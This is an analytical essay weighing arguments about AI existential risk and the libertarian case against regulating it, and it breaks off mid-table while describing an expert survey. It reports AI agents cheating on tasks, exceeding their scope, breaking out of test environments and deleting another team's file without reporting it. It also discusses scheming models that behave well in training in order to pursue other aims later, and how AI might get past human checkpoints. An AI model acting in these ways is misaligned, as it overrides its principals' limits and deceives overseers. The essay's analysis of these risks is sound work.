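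Müller and Cannon have shown that advocates can't assume a superintelligence would never reconsider its goals, but not that it would arrive at goals that are safe for people. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, so moral reflection wouldn't guarantee safety. Their objection also fits Carlsmith's version of the argument poorly, because his first premise requires planning, strategy and an understanding of power, and the objection applies only if those abilities bring moral concern with them. Müller and Cannon also acknowledge that they may be wrong, and that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI might cause a catastrophe.

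However, the orthogonality thesis supports advocates' case less than they sometimes suggest. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that they go from claiming that hostile goals are possible to exaggerating how likely those goals are. That likelihood depends on how the AI is trained.

### The counting argument

A counting argument concludes that a system will probably go wrong because there are many more ways to go wrong than right. Suppose a system has to answer ten yes-or-no questions, and its trainers check only six of the answers. There are 16 ways to answer the other four, and only one gets them all right. If every set of answers that passes the six checks were equally likely, the system would get at least one unchecked question wrong 15 times out of 16.

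Carlsmith has used an argument of this form about goals. He calls a model a "schemer" if it behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other aim later. Almost any aim could lead a model to do this, while only a few fairly specific aims would make it behave well without scheming, so in that sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

Belrose and Pope (2024) respond with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Researchers trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits, using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Nearly every function that fits those examples gets most other sums wrong, so a counting argument predicts that the network will fail on new ones. But such networks do learn to add. In another experiment, researchers found many close neighbours of a network produced by ordinary training. These neighbours did almost perfectly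 on the training data but no better than chance on new data, while the ordinarily trained network got 98.5% of new cases right. Training evidently doesn't pick at random among the solutions that fit.

In the toy example, suppose training favours regular patterns, so that the correct set of answers is 100 times as likely as each of the 15 wrong ones. The system then gets everything right 100 times out of 115, or about 87% of the time, even though there are still 15 ways to go wrong. Counting the possible sets of answers can't show how likely the system is to go wrong, because that also depends on how likely each set is.

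Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. This figure is much harder to defend than their parody. A commenter on the essay points out that a network with the wrong rule for addition makes mistakes, which training can correct, whereas a competent schemer makes none during training, whatever its aim. A preference for simple solutions may not help either, because many unwanted aims are as simple as the intended one. The commenter assumes, however, that the model can already plan ahead and deceive. Belrose and Pope doubt that trained networks contain a separate "goal" that could be wrong in this way. They think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people then describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

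A video-game experiment discussed in the same exchange provides evidence for both sides. A program was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learnt the unintended goal of going right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training rounds fixed this, but the trainers had to know what to vary.

The number of ways to go wrong also depends on how one counts them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle about drawing a random straight line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle is one third if one picks the line's two ends at random, a half if one picks a random point along a radius as its midpoint, and a quarter if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. Nobody can say which answer is correct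 without knowing how the line is drawn. The post accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, but argues that they should make people uncertain about AI goals instead of confident of doom.

One commenter objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any way of counting. The author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Carlsmith's third premise, Alignment Difficulty, concerns whether training produces safe goals as easily. Counting possible goals isn't enough to establish a high probability for that premise, nor does the success of networks at addition justify one as low as 0.1%.

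### Whether anyone can test the claim

Andreessen complains that the claim of existential risk is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show it to be false, and that it contradicts itself. Müller and Cannon make the strongest version of the charge of contradiction, which is that the same machine would have to be brilliant at achieving its goals but unable to judge them. Häggström's reply applies to this version.

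The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against some advocates. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that AI trained by anything like today's methods would end up with alien preferences and, once powerful enough, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* replies that they rely on metaphor and an analogy with evolution, without clear premises or a theory that data could refute.

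*Why They Disagree*, by Koçak, Puranam and Truong, offers a way to check this argument one premise at a time. The researchers used several language models to break down the arguments in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They did not assess whether the premises were true. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims, which evidence can bear on, and rarely about present facts.

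LeCun, for example, predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them. He also claims that the assistant will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. People will be able to test all three claims over time. They can also check Yampolskiy's premise about bug-free software against the record of existing systems. But he also compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and no experiment could show whether that comparison is apt.

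He concludes that nobody can guarantee safety for ever. That is a weaker claim than it sounds, since nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never fall either. He argues that AI differs from a bridge because there would be no second attempt, which is one of the points on which he and LeCun disagree.

Carlsmith's version is easier to test, because it has a deadline and people would presumably notice the damage described in its fourth premise before the permanent disempowerment in the fifth. Someone who says that AI will kill everyone, but gives no date or earlier sign, is open to Andreessen's charge, and so is a sceptic who says that people will always be able to turn AI off.

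### Whether people would step in

Academics had mostly scrutinised the case for existential risk, so Swoboda and colleagues set out to scrutinise popular objections to it in the same way. They collected statements from interviews, opinion pieces and books, rewrote them as numbered premises leading to a conclusion, and asked whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. This format makes weak steps easy to find, but they don't claim that any particular critic holds every premise, so a critic may fairly answer that they never relied on the weak step. The paper covers the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and two arguments about human control.

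According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI is dangerous because people are careless, overconfident, biased or malicious. Fixing those faults would therefore deal with the danger, and nobody would need to spend much on studying AI takeovers.

| Step in the argument | Verdict of Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty | True of some risks, doubtful as a claim about all of them |
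| 2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties | Has some support, but people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough |
| 3. So people can reduce the risk in this way | Follows from 1 and 2 |
| 4. There are other good reasons to reduce these frailties | Plausible |
| 5. Given 3 and 4, there is little need to devote significant resources to takeover scenarios | Not established, because finding out which frailties matter may require studying those scenarios |

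The first step has a possible counterexample, because several research groups might each act sensibly and still create a danger when someone combines their results. A defender can call that human frailty too, perhaps a failure to work together. But if every harm from technology counts as human frailty, the first step is true by definition and gives no guidance. Swoboda and colleagues also note that Hinton and LeCun judge the risk so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, which is a poor sign for humanity's ability to manage it.

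According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and people could intervene at each one. For example, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the simplest version of the argument: "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued that AI would have reason to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

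Swoboda and colleagues think most people would accept the first premise, since even those who called for a pause in 2023 treated that moment as a checkpoint. They find only one of the five items in the second premise promising, which is the decision whether to build a superintelligence. They argue that anyone relying on the other four underestimates what a superintelligence could do, because it could obtain resources and access without permission and would prepare for a shutdown. They also doubt the third premise, because people might not recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and might not cooperate to prevent it. No leading AI company joined the 2023 pause, for example.

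The paper's case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. A system like that can get around people by definition. This tells us much less about a system that writes software better than anyone but can't run a power station. If AI improves gradually, such systems will come first, and people will have a chance to learn from them. The checkpoints argument is therefore stronger than the paper suggests for the next generation of AI, but about as weak as the paper suggests for the superintelligence that advocates usually have in mind.

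Eric Schmidt's question of whether people would notice AI getting out of control now has a partial answer. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of its agents' incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. People did notice eventually, and these agents were far from superintelligent. An argument that relies on timely intervention needs evidence that people can notice sooner.

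### What AI agents have done so far

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that six of them came out in September, the first published under a new disclosure framework. The four published in October involved financial, medical and government data.

These cases show that such behaviour happens, but not how often. OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and readers don't know how many runs they came from. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes one that the company left out, in which agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI chose not to disclose it because it resembled others the company had already shared.

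*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, scores each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to conceal this. It counts 25 incidents with elements of both, including five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. According to the catalogue, routine monitoring could have caught every incident on its list, if anyone had applied it. That supports LeCun's view that engineers can manage the problem, as long as companies do the monitoring.

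Tests are a better guide to frequency. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a loophole to score well without doing the job properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models on this test and averages the share of cheating runs over 25 scenarios. It keeps the test items private, so that developers can't train on them. The results vary enormously:

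| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

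Other testers use different tasks and definitions, so their rates differ from Gray Swan's and aren't directly comparable. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules and gets the agent to its goal by a shortcut. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, four of the models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, cheated between 9.1% and 14.1% of the time.

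### Two readings of the same behaviour

Sceptics can explain much of this without supposing that AI systems have dangerous aims. The agent that deleted the file had instructions to free up space, and people had decided what it could delete and how to word its task. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and often as allowed. The institute thinks this may reflect genuine misunderstanding. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. That looks more like an over-literal attempt to pass a test, in an environment that people had failed to secure, than a bid for power.

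Sceptics also object to the vocabulary. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper on research into AI scheming, criticised the habit of describing AI behaviour in terms of human intentions. In its headline on OpenAI's six September reports, Fortune described agents as "going rogue", while ABC News called the behaviour in the same reports "unexpected or concerning". "Rogue" suggests a motive, and the two sides disagree about whether the agents have anything like one.

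Risk advocates can accept nearly all of this and still be worried. Carlsmith's fourth premise, Power-Seeking, doesn't require malice or even an understanding of the rules. Agents that break into another company's computers to pass a test have gained access because it was useful for their goal, which is what instrumental convergence predicts. Over-literal obedience can also do harm, as it does in the story of King Midas. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the worry that such a model will cause more serious trouble where more is at stake. Research that Anthropic published in August, mentioned in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives some evidence for this, because models that learnt to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Even low rates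 of cheating produce many cases when agents are used widely. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs will cheat about 8,000 times in a million.

If agents cheat because they misunderstand what people want, a clear prohibition should nearly end the cheating, whereas some should continue if training has taught them to pursue the score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this on 22 models with 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions, which listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate by about three quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%, as the sceptics' reading predicts. But eight models still cheated under those instructions, and cheating increased in four, which misunderstanding doesn't easily explain.

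The sceptics' reading would also be much stronger if cheating kept falling over several generations of models as agents took on longer and riskier work, in real use as well as in tests. Google's two models in the table seem to fit this trend, with 62.8% for the older and 8.0% for the newer, but Flash models are smaller and cheaper, so the difference may have little to do with progress in alignment.

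The evidence that would most favour the advocates is agents that, across unrelated tasks, state a rule correctly and then break it, or gather access and resources the task doesn't need. Gathering unneeded access would matter more, because Carlsmith's fifth premise requires power-seeking that keeps growing, and an agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no use for more power once it has passed. If agents that can state the rule almost never break it, and stop once the task is done, premises 4 and 5 become much less likely for systems of this kind. OpenAI could narrow the dispute now by publishing how many runs its 19 cases came from, and in how many of those cases the agent had been clearly told not to do what it did.

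## Weighing the libertarian and pro-innovation case against regulating for catastrophe

Someone can accept that AI agents break rules, and even that a later system might do enormous harm, and still oppose laws written to prevent that harm. Libertarian and pro-innovation writers argue that such laws have costs, that they may not work, and that the companies they cover may end up shaping them. These are objections to the remedy, so they could hold even if Carlsmith's argument is sound.

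### What these writers want instead

Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made much of this case. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he contrasts two defaults. Under "permissionless innovation", people may develop and release new technology freely, with legal intervention when harm appears. Under the precautionary principle, they must wait for a regulator's approval. Thierer favors permissionless innovation for AI, but accepts that autonomous weapons and automated policing with facial recognition may need precautionary rules.

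The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, published a companion argument about rhetoric. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) describe a cycle in which frightening claims attract coverage, coverage puts pressure on politicians, and politicians propose rules to match the most frightening claim. They say that calling the reaction a panic doesn't make the technology harmless, but they want lawmakers to respond to actual harms, not hypothetical ones.

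Andreessen goes further in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argues that it is a category error to think AI will decide to kill people, because AI is not alive and wants nothing. He would let large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they can, let open-source AI spread freely, and use AI to defend against people who misuse it.

The claim that libertarians want no rules fits Andreessen better than Thierer. In his 2025 testimony to a House hearing, *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer asked Congress to override state laws on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. He also said that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation should oversee the safety of those models, and that Congress could consider transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

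### Benefits that nobody sees

A regulator's mistake is harder to see when it blocks a useful product than when it approves a dangerous one, because the people who would have benefited rarely find out. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* illustrates this with beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to approve drugs before anyone can sell them, first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It was written in response to Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, who had said the Trump administration might let companies release advanced AI only once it was "proven safe", like a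 drug.

Thierer lists other hidden harms, including higher prices, fewer jobs and products that never get made. He also argues that precaution slows learning, because engineers find out what works by trying things, and he cites nuclear power as a technology that regulation kept from improving. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues add that fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power, and that closing existing plants causes more deaths than it prevents.

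However, the beta-blocker estimate covers only the harm from delaying drugs. An FDA reviewer also held up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had approved it. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of the technology industry, credits the FDA with turning a market of "snake oil salesmen" into one that draws people to the United States to buy drugs. A fair count would subtract the deaths that screening prevented from the deaths that delay caused, and nobody has such a count for AI.

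The case against an "FDA for AI" also depends on what the agency would do. Carpenter (2024), a political scientist who studies the FDA, writes that libertarian critics "may have it right", but that people have to specify the design before they can judge it. An "FDA for AI" could mean any screening process, or a full licence for every product. The argument from hidden benefits is strong against rules that hold back a release until somebody proves it safe, but much weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident, which delays very little.

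### What regulators can know

Thierer points out that a regulator can't define risk without first defining harm, and that even experts disagree about which harms from AI matter most. A rule written early may therefore address the wrong danger, or describe a technology that no longer exists when the rule takes effect. He also told Congress that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. This last point is about who should regulate frontier AI, and Thierer says a federal agency should.

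Another answer is to rely on regulators who already know an industry. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing frontier models. A medical regulator knows more about hospitals than an AI regulator would, but rules for the industries that use AI don't cover a model that its developer has not yet released. No hospital, bank or power company was involved when models broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026.

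The knowledge problem also weakens the sceptics' case, because regulators who can't tell which models are dangerous can't assume that any particular model is safe. They should therefore gather information, which companies won't always volunteer. OpenAI, for example, took months to discover and disclose two incidents that it rated critical. Regulators' ignorance is a good reason to distrust detailed technical mandates, but it doesn't justify opposing compulsory reporting, which is one form of the transparency that Thierer told Congress it could consider.

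### Liability after the fact

If regulators know too little to act early, the law can make whoever causes harm pay for it afterward. Thierer says every state already has general laws that cover harmful uses of AI, and he quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office to that effect. Companies that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them, and they can choose the cheapest method without asking an official. This approach works well for faulty products and most fraud.

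Liability works less well as the harm gets larger, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion causes an accident that kills 100,000 people. At $10 million a death, a figure US agencies commonly use, the damage is $1 trillion. The owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their financial incentive to prevent the accident reflects only a tenth of the harm. Liability provides no incentive to prevent an accident that would kill everyone, because no court would be left to hear the case. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap for mid-sized disasters, but no insurer could cover the largest.

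Adaptation has a similar limit. People learnt to use electricity safely after some early deaths, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues observe that acting on the initial panic would have done society great harm. Thierer quotes Bostrom's objection that trial and error is unsuitable for existential risk, since nobody learns from an error that ends everything. Thierer answers that this doesn't automatically make precaution the right default. He is correct, but he still needs some other way to deal with such errors. Courts and gradual improvement may be adequate for a catastrophe that only just meets California's definition.

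The case also contains a tension over liability. Anyone who offers liability as the alternative to regulation needs it to be strong enough to change what companies do, but Weiss-Blatt and colleagues criticise proposals to expand legal liability for AI as a response to "hypothetical harms that have not yet developed".

### What happened without a law

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, Chilson and Thierer (2026) considered this far worse than the licensing they had already opposed. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes their prediction that "arbitrary, unexplained" interventions will make companies hold back new models. They objected while acknowledging that readers might well dislike Anthropic's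 own approach to regulation, which suggests they were applying a principle and not just taking sides against a company.

Londoño (2026), at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reached a similar verdict in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*. *Leviathan Waking*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares the episode to a country that barely regulates medicines and then bans one indefinitely over a side effect. It describes policy as going from "implausibly laissez-faire" to "incomprehensibly strict" within weeks.

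The case for waiting assumes that companies will be free to innovate if there is no new law, and the episode weakens that assumption. Governments already have powers that frightened officials will use. A narrow law that set out what a company must do and when the government may step in might leave developers with more freedom than no law. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, comes close to this position. He expects the new Congress to want heavy regulation and the president to threaten a veto, and he sees room between them for light rules that deal with the main concerns.

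### Surveillance and concentrated power

Enforcing a worldwide limit on AI would require finding out who is breaking it. Thierer discusses five control measures that Bostrom has proposed for dangerous technologies, including restricting materials, deterring offenders and using surveillance to intercept them. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues recall a 2019 talk in which Bostrom described a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras that would let the authorities watch everyone. Other proposals would put tracking devices in computer chips, or confine advanced research to a single guarded "island". Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that break an international ban.

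The critics quote the researcher Maxwell Tabarrok's reply to Bostrom that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk". This fits Bostrom's definition, under which a permanent world tyranny that prevented any better future would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) makes a similar objection to a US bill, which it describes as "comprehensive government control" of AI and advanced computing.

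The more people who could break a limit, the more surveillance it needs. Only a few companies can now train a frontier model, because training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors could watch their data centres without watching anyone's home. Thierer replies that code is intangible and that researchers can do AI work on ordinary computers. This is more convincing about copying a finished model than about training the next one, but it will become more convincing about training as the computing power required falls. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, it would fall about a thousandfold in ten years, and a rule that once covered a few companies would have to cover thousands. A temporary limit is therefore much easier to reconcile with a free society than a permanent one.

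The critics also use nuclear weapons as a precedent. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that life might end before the century did unless one government held all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and people survived. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues conclude that countries managed the danger voluntarily and mostly peacefully. But Thierer's own study mentions the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the international agency that supports it, and it credits international effort with helping to cut the number of warheads from over 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000. He adds that nobody can say how much of the success came from agreements and how much from the cost of making the weapons. The history counts against the claim that only a world government can help, but it doesn't show that countries can manage without binding agreements.

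### Rivals who may not stop

Thierer argues that no major power will agree to hold back its AI while its adversaries advance theirs. In April 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, he told a House subcommittee that China had caught up. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) applies the argument to open models, which anyone can download, and warns that American fear of them is giving China an advantage. If a US rule merely moves the most dangerous work abroad, Americans lose the benefits of that work without becoming any safer.

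This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone. Whether it rules out an agreement depends on what each side prefers. If each government values winning so much that it would race even if the other stopped, an agreement will collapse as soon as either can cheat. But if each fears losing control of AI more than it wants to win, each would rather stop as long as the other does too, and the problem is mostly how to check that both have stopped. That situation resembles arms control, which rivals have managed before.

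The argument from rivals therefore depends partly on the question it is supposed to bypass, because reaching superintelligence first benefits a country only if it can control what it builds. A government that accepted Carlsmith's argument would have less reason to race than one that rejected it. In either case, competition with rivals is not a reason to oppose rules that barely slow anyone down, such as requirements to report incidents or protect models from theft. Better protection against theft would also help the United States keep its lead.

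### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how regulation can serve people who never speak up for it. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the legal competition had to close. The two groups didn't need to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, while the bootleggers cared about the form of the law, because they benefited from a ban on legal sales but would have been ruined by a serious attempt to stop people drinking.

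Andreessen applies this to AI. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected their companies from start-ups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain. Vice President JD Vance made a similar suggestion at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

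Fixed compliance costs do burden small companies more than large ones. Thierer quotes the maxim that "paperwork favors the powerful". If complying with a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $10 million spends half.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also accuse companies of "AI Panic Marketing". A company that warns of its product's terrible power is also advertising that power. This can be done through headlines alone, while regulatory capture requires a law with particular clauses. Evidence that a company benefits from frightening publicity therefore does not by itself show that it is seeking protection from competitors.

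Yandle's model also can't show that the Baptists are wrong. Alcohol did as much damage on Sundays whether or not bootleggers grew rich. What the model does predict is which clauses each group will fight for, and that makes it testable:

| Clause | Who bears most of the burden | Lobbying that would suggest capture |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer needs a licence | Small companies, because the cost is largely fixed | Large companies ask for it and oppose exemptions |
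| Duties apply only above a high threshold of cost or revenue | The largest companies | Large companies try to lower the threshold |
| Developers answer for copies that others have modified | Open-source developers, who can't control the copies | Companies with closed models ask for it |
| Developers must publish safety plans | Large companies that don't yet have one | Companies that already publish plans ask for it |

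Some evidence fits the charge. In 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. But OpenAI also proposed exempting companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold, and a company worried about small rivals would want the opposite. The proposal would still restrain a small rival that grew past the threshold, so it doesn't entirely clear OpenAI.

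The fight over California's SB 1047 is harder to explain as regulatory capture. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups fell outside it. Most of the largest companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed it, and so did Andreessen's investment firm. Open-source developers objected more specifically to duties that would still apply to a model after other people had altered it, and that clause is where a capture theorist should look first.

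Anthropic's conduct complicates both sides' arguments. It asked for changes to SB 1047, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred, and then wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic. A company trying to crush start-ups would not back a law that spares them its heaviest duties. Yet Anthropic already published the kind of safety plan the law requires, so it had less to do to comply than a large rival without one. A company that supports regulation while softening the clauses that bind it is also pursuing its own interests, though in a different way from Yandle's bootleggers.

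Companies can also profit when there is no rule. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, and it and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a super PAC (a political committee that can spend without limit on elections) to oppose strict state laws. Anyone who discounts Altman's request for licences because of commercial interest has to discount Andreessen's opposition to them for the same reason. The best records for applying the test are companies' letters to legislators and the amendments they propose, because these refer to specific clauses. US lobbying disclosures usually list the bill and the amount spent but not the side the company took. Speeches about responsibility or freedom are poor evidence of either motive because they commit a company to nothing.

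### What reducing the risk is worth

Thierer told Congress that any policy on AI should pass a strict cost-benefit analysis. Economists have tried to supply part of one. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US agencies put on a life when they assess safety rules, which is about $10 million. That number describes how much people will give up to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth:

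1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

US output is about $85,000 per person a year, so this is more than a year's income for the whole country. Spread over 20 years, it comes to 5% or 6% of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

People would pay the full $100,000 only for a policy that removed the entire risk. Jones therefore builds a model with three main unknowns: the size of the risk, the share that unlimited spending could remove, and how quickly spending removes that share. In his central case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67%.

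Jones also gives a rule for when to spend nothing. Multiply the years available by the effectiveness of spending and by the value of the removable risk, measured in years of income. If the answer is below 1, the first dollar of spending already costs more than it is worth. The central case scores 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change from the central case | Score | Best annual spending |
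|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 15.8% of output |
| Risk is 0.5% | 1.5 | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 1.2 | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only 20% of the removable risk | 1.2 | 7.2% |
| Risk is 0.1% | 0.3 | Nothing |
| Only 10% of the risk is removable | 0.6 | Nothing |
| A year's output removes only 10% of the removable risk | 0.6 | Nothing |

The score only approximates Jones's exact model, and it shows whether to spend anything, not how much. In the exact model, with the other assumptions at their central values, spending nothing is best once the risk falls below about a quarter of 1%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the unknowns drawn at random, including risks anywhere from zero to 2%. Spending at least 1% of output was best in 65% of them, and spending nothing, the libertarian answer, was best in 33%.

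None of this depends on valuing future generations, which Jones leaves out of his central case. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Leaving out future people also keeps this method from justifying huge sacrifices to avert very unlikely catastrophes, since removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth at most $10 a person.

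*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also supports heavy spending. It finds that even at a risk of about 1%, the low figure LeCun accepts, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year in exchange for a future in which abundance is certain, though no actual policy offers that certainty.

### When the libertarian conclusion holds

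Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He doesn't assess rules that would delay AI development. A libertarian could accept his entire paper and favour paying for safety research over regulation, but would be less welcoming of a tax on AI chips, which he suggests as one way to raise the money.

His starting point can still be used to judge a rule. A rule is worth having if:

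$10 million × risk of death × share of the risk removed > cost of the rule per person

The left-hand side gives the most that the rule may cost each person in total:

| Risk of death from AI | Rule removes 1% of the risk | Rule removes 10% | Rule removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 | $100 | $500 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

The libertarian arguments affect estimates of both the harm a rule does and the share of the risk it removes. The loss of freedom and of hidden benefits adds to the harm. Regulators' ignorance and foreign rivals reduce the share of the risk removed. If a rule put a more reckless developer in the lead, it would increase the risk and be a mistake even if it did no other harm. Good liability law would also leave less risk for the rule to remove.

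Suppose a licensing scheme delays advanced AI by one year, and that AI would eventually raise incomes by 10% and prevent one death a year for every 1,000 people, about a ninth of US deaths. The delay would cost about $8,500 a person in lost income and, at $10 million a life, another $10,000 in lost lives, for a total of $18,500. The second figure puts the beta-blocker argument in the same units as the argument for safety. If each person's risk of dying from AI is 0.1%, the libertarians are right to oppose the scheme, because removing all of that risk is worth only $10,000 a person. If the risk is 1%, the scheme has to remove about a fifth of it to be worthwhile, and if the risk is 5%, about 4% of it.

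In earlier work, Jones found that quite large risks can be worth taking if AI both speeds up growth and reduces ordinary mortality. The prospect of medical benefits from AI is therefore one of the better arguments against delay, but a sceptic who expects little from AI can't use it.

A reporting rule that causes no delay is much easier to justify. Even if compliance cost the country $10 billion a year, that would be about $30 a person, or $300 over ten years. If the risk is 0.1%, the rule would be worth its cost if it removed 3% of that risk.

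## Checking how each side makes its case: surveys, probabilities, publicity and tone

Whether a rule is worth its cost depends on the risk of death from AI, and the figures people give for that risk usually come from surveys. Sceptics object to the surveys, and many object to giving extinction a probability at all. They also complain about the tone of the warnings and the publicity around them, and risk advocates make similar complaints about the campaign against them. Some of these faults are reasons to doubt the claim, some are only reasons to trust the speaker less, and a few are neither.

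### The survey behind the 5% figure

The most quoted number comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 their research group, AI Impacts, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people. Each of them got one of three versions of a question about extinction, at random:

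| What the question asked | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
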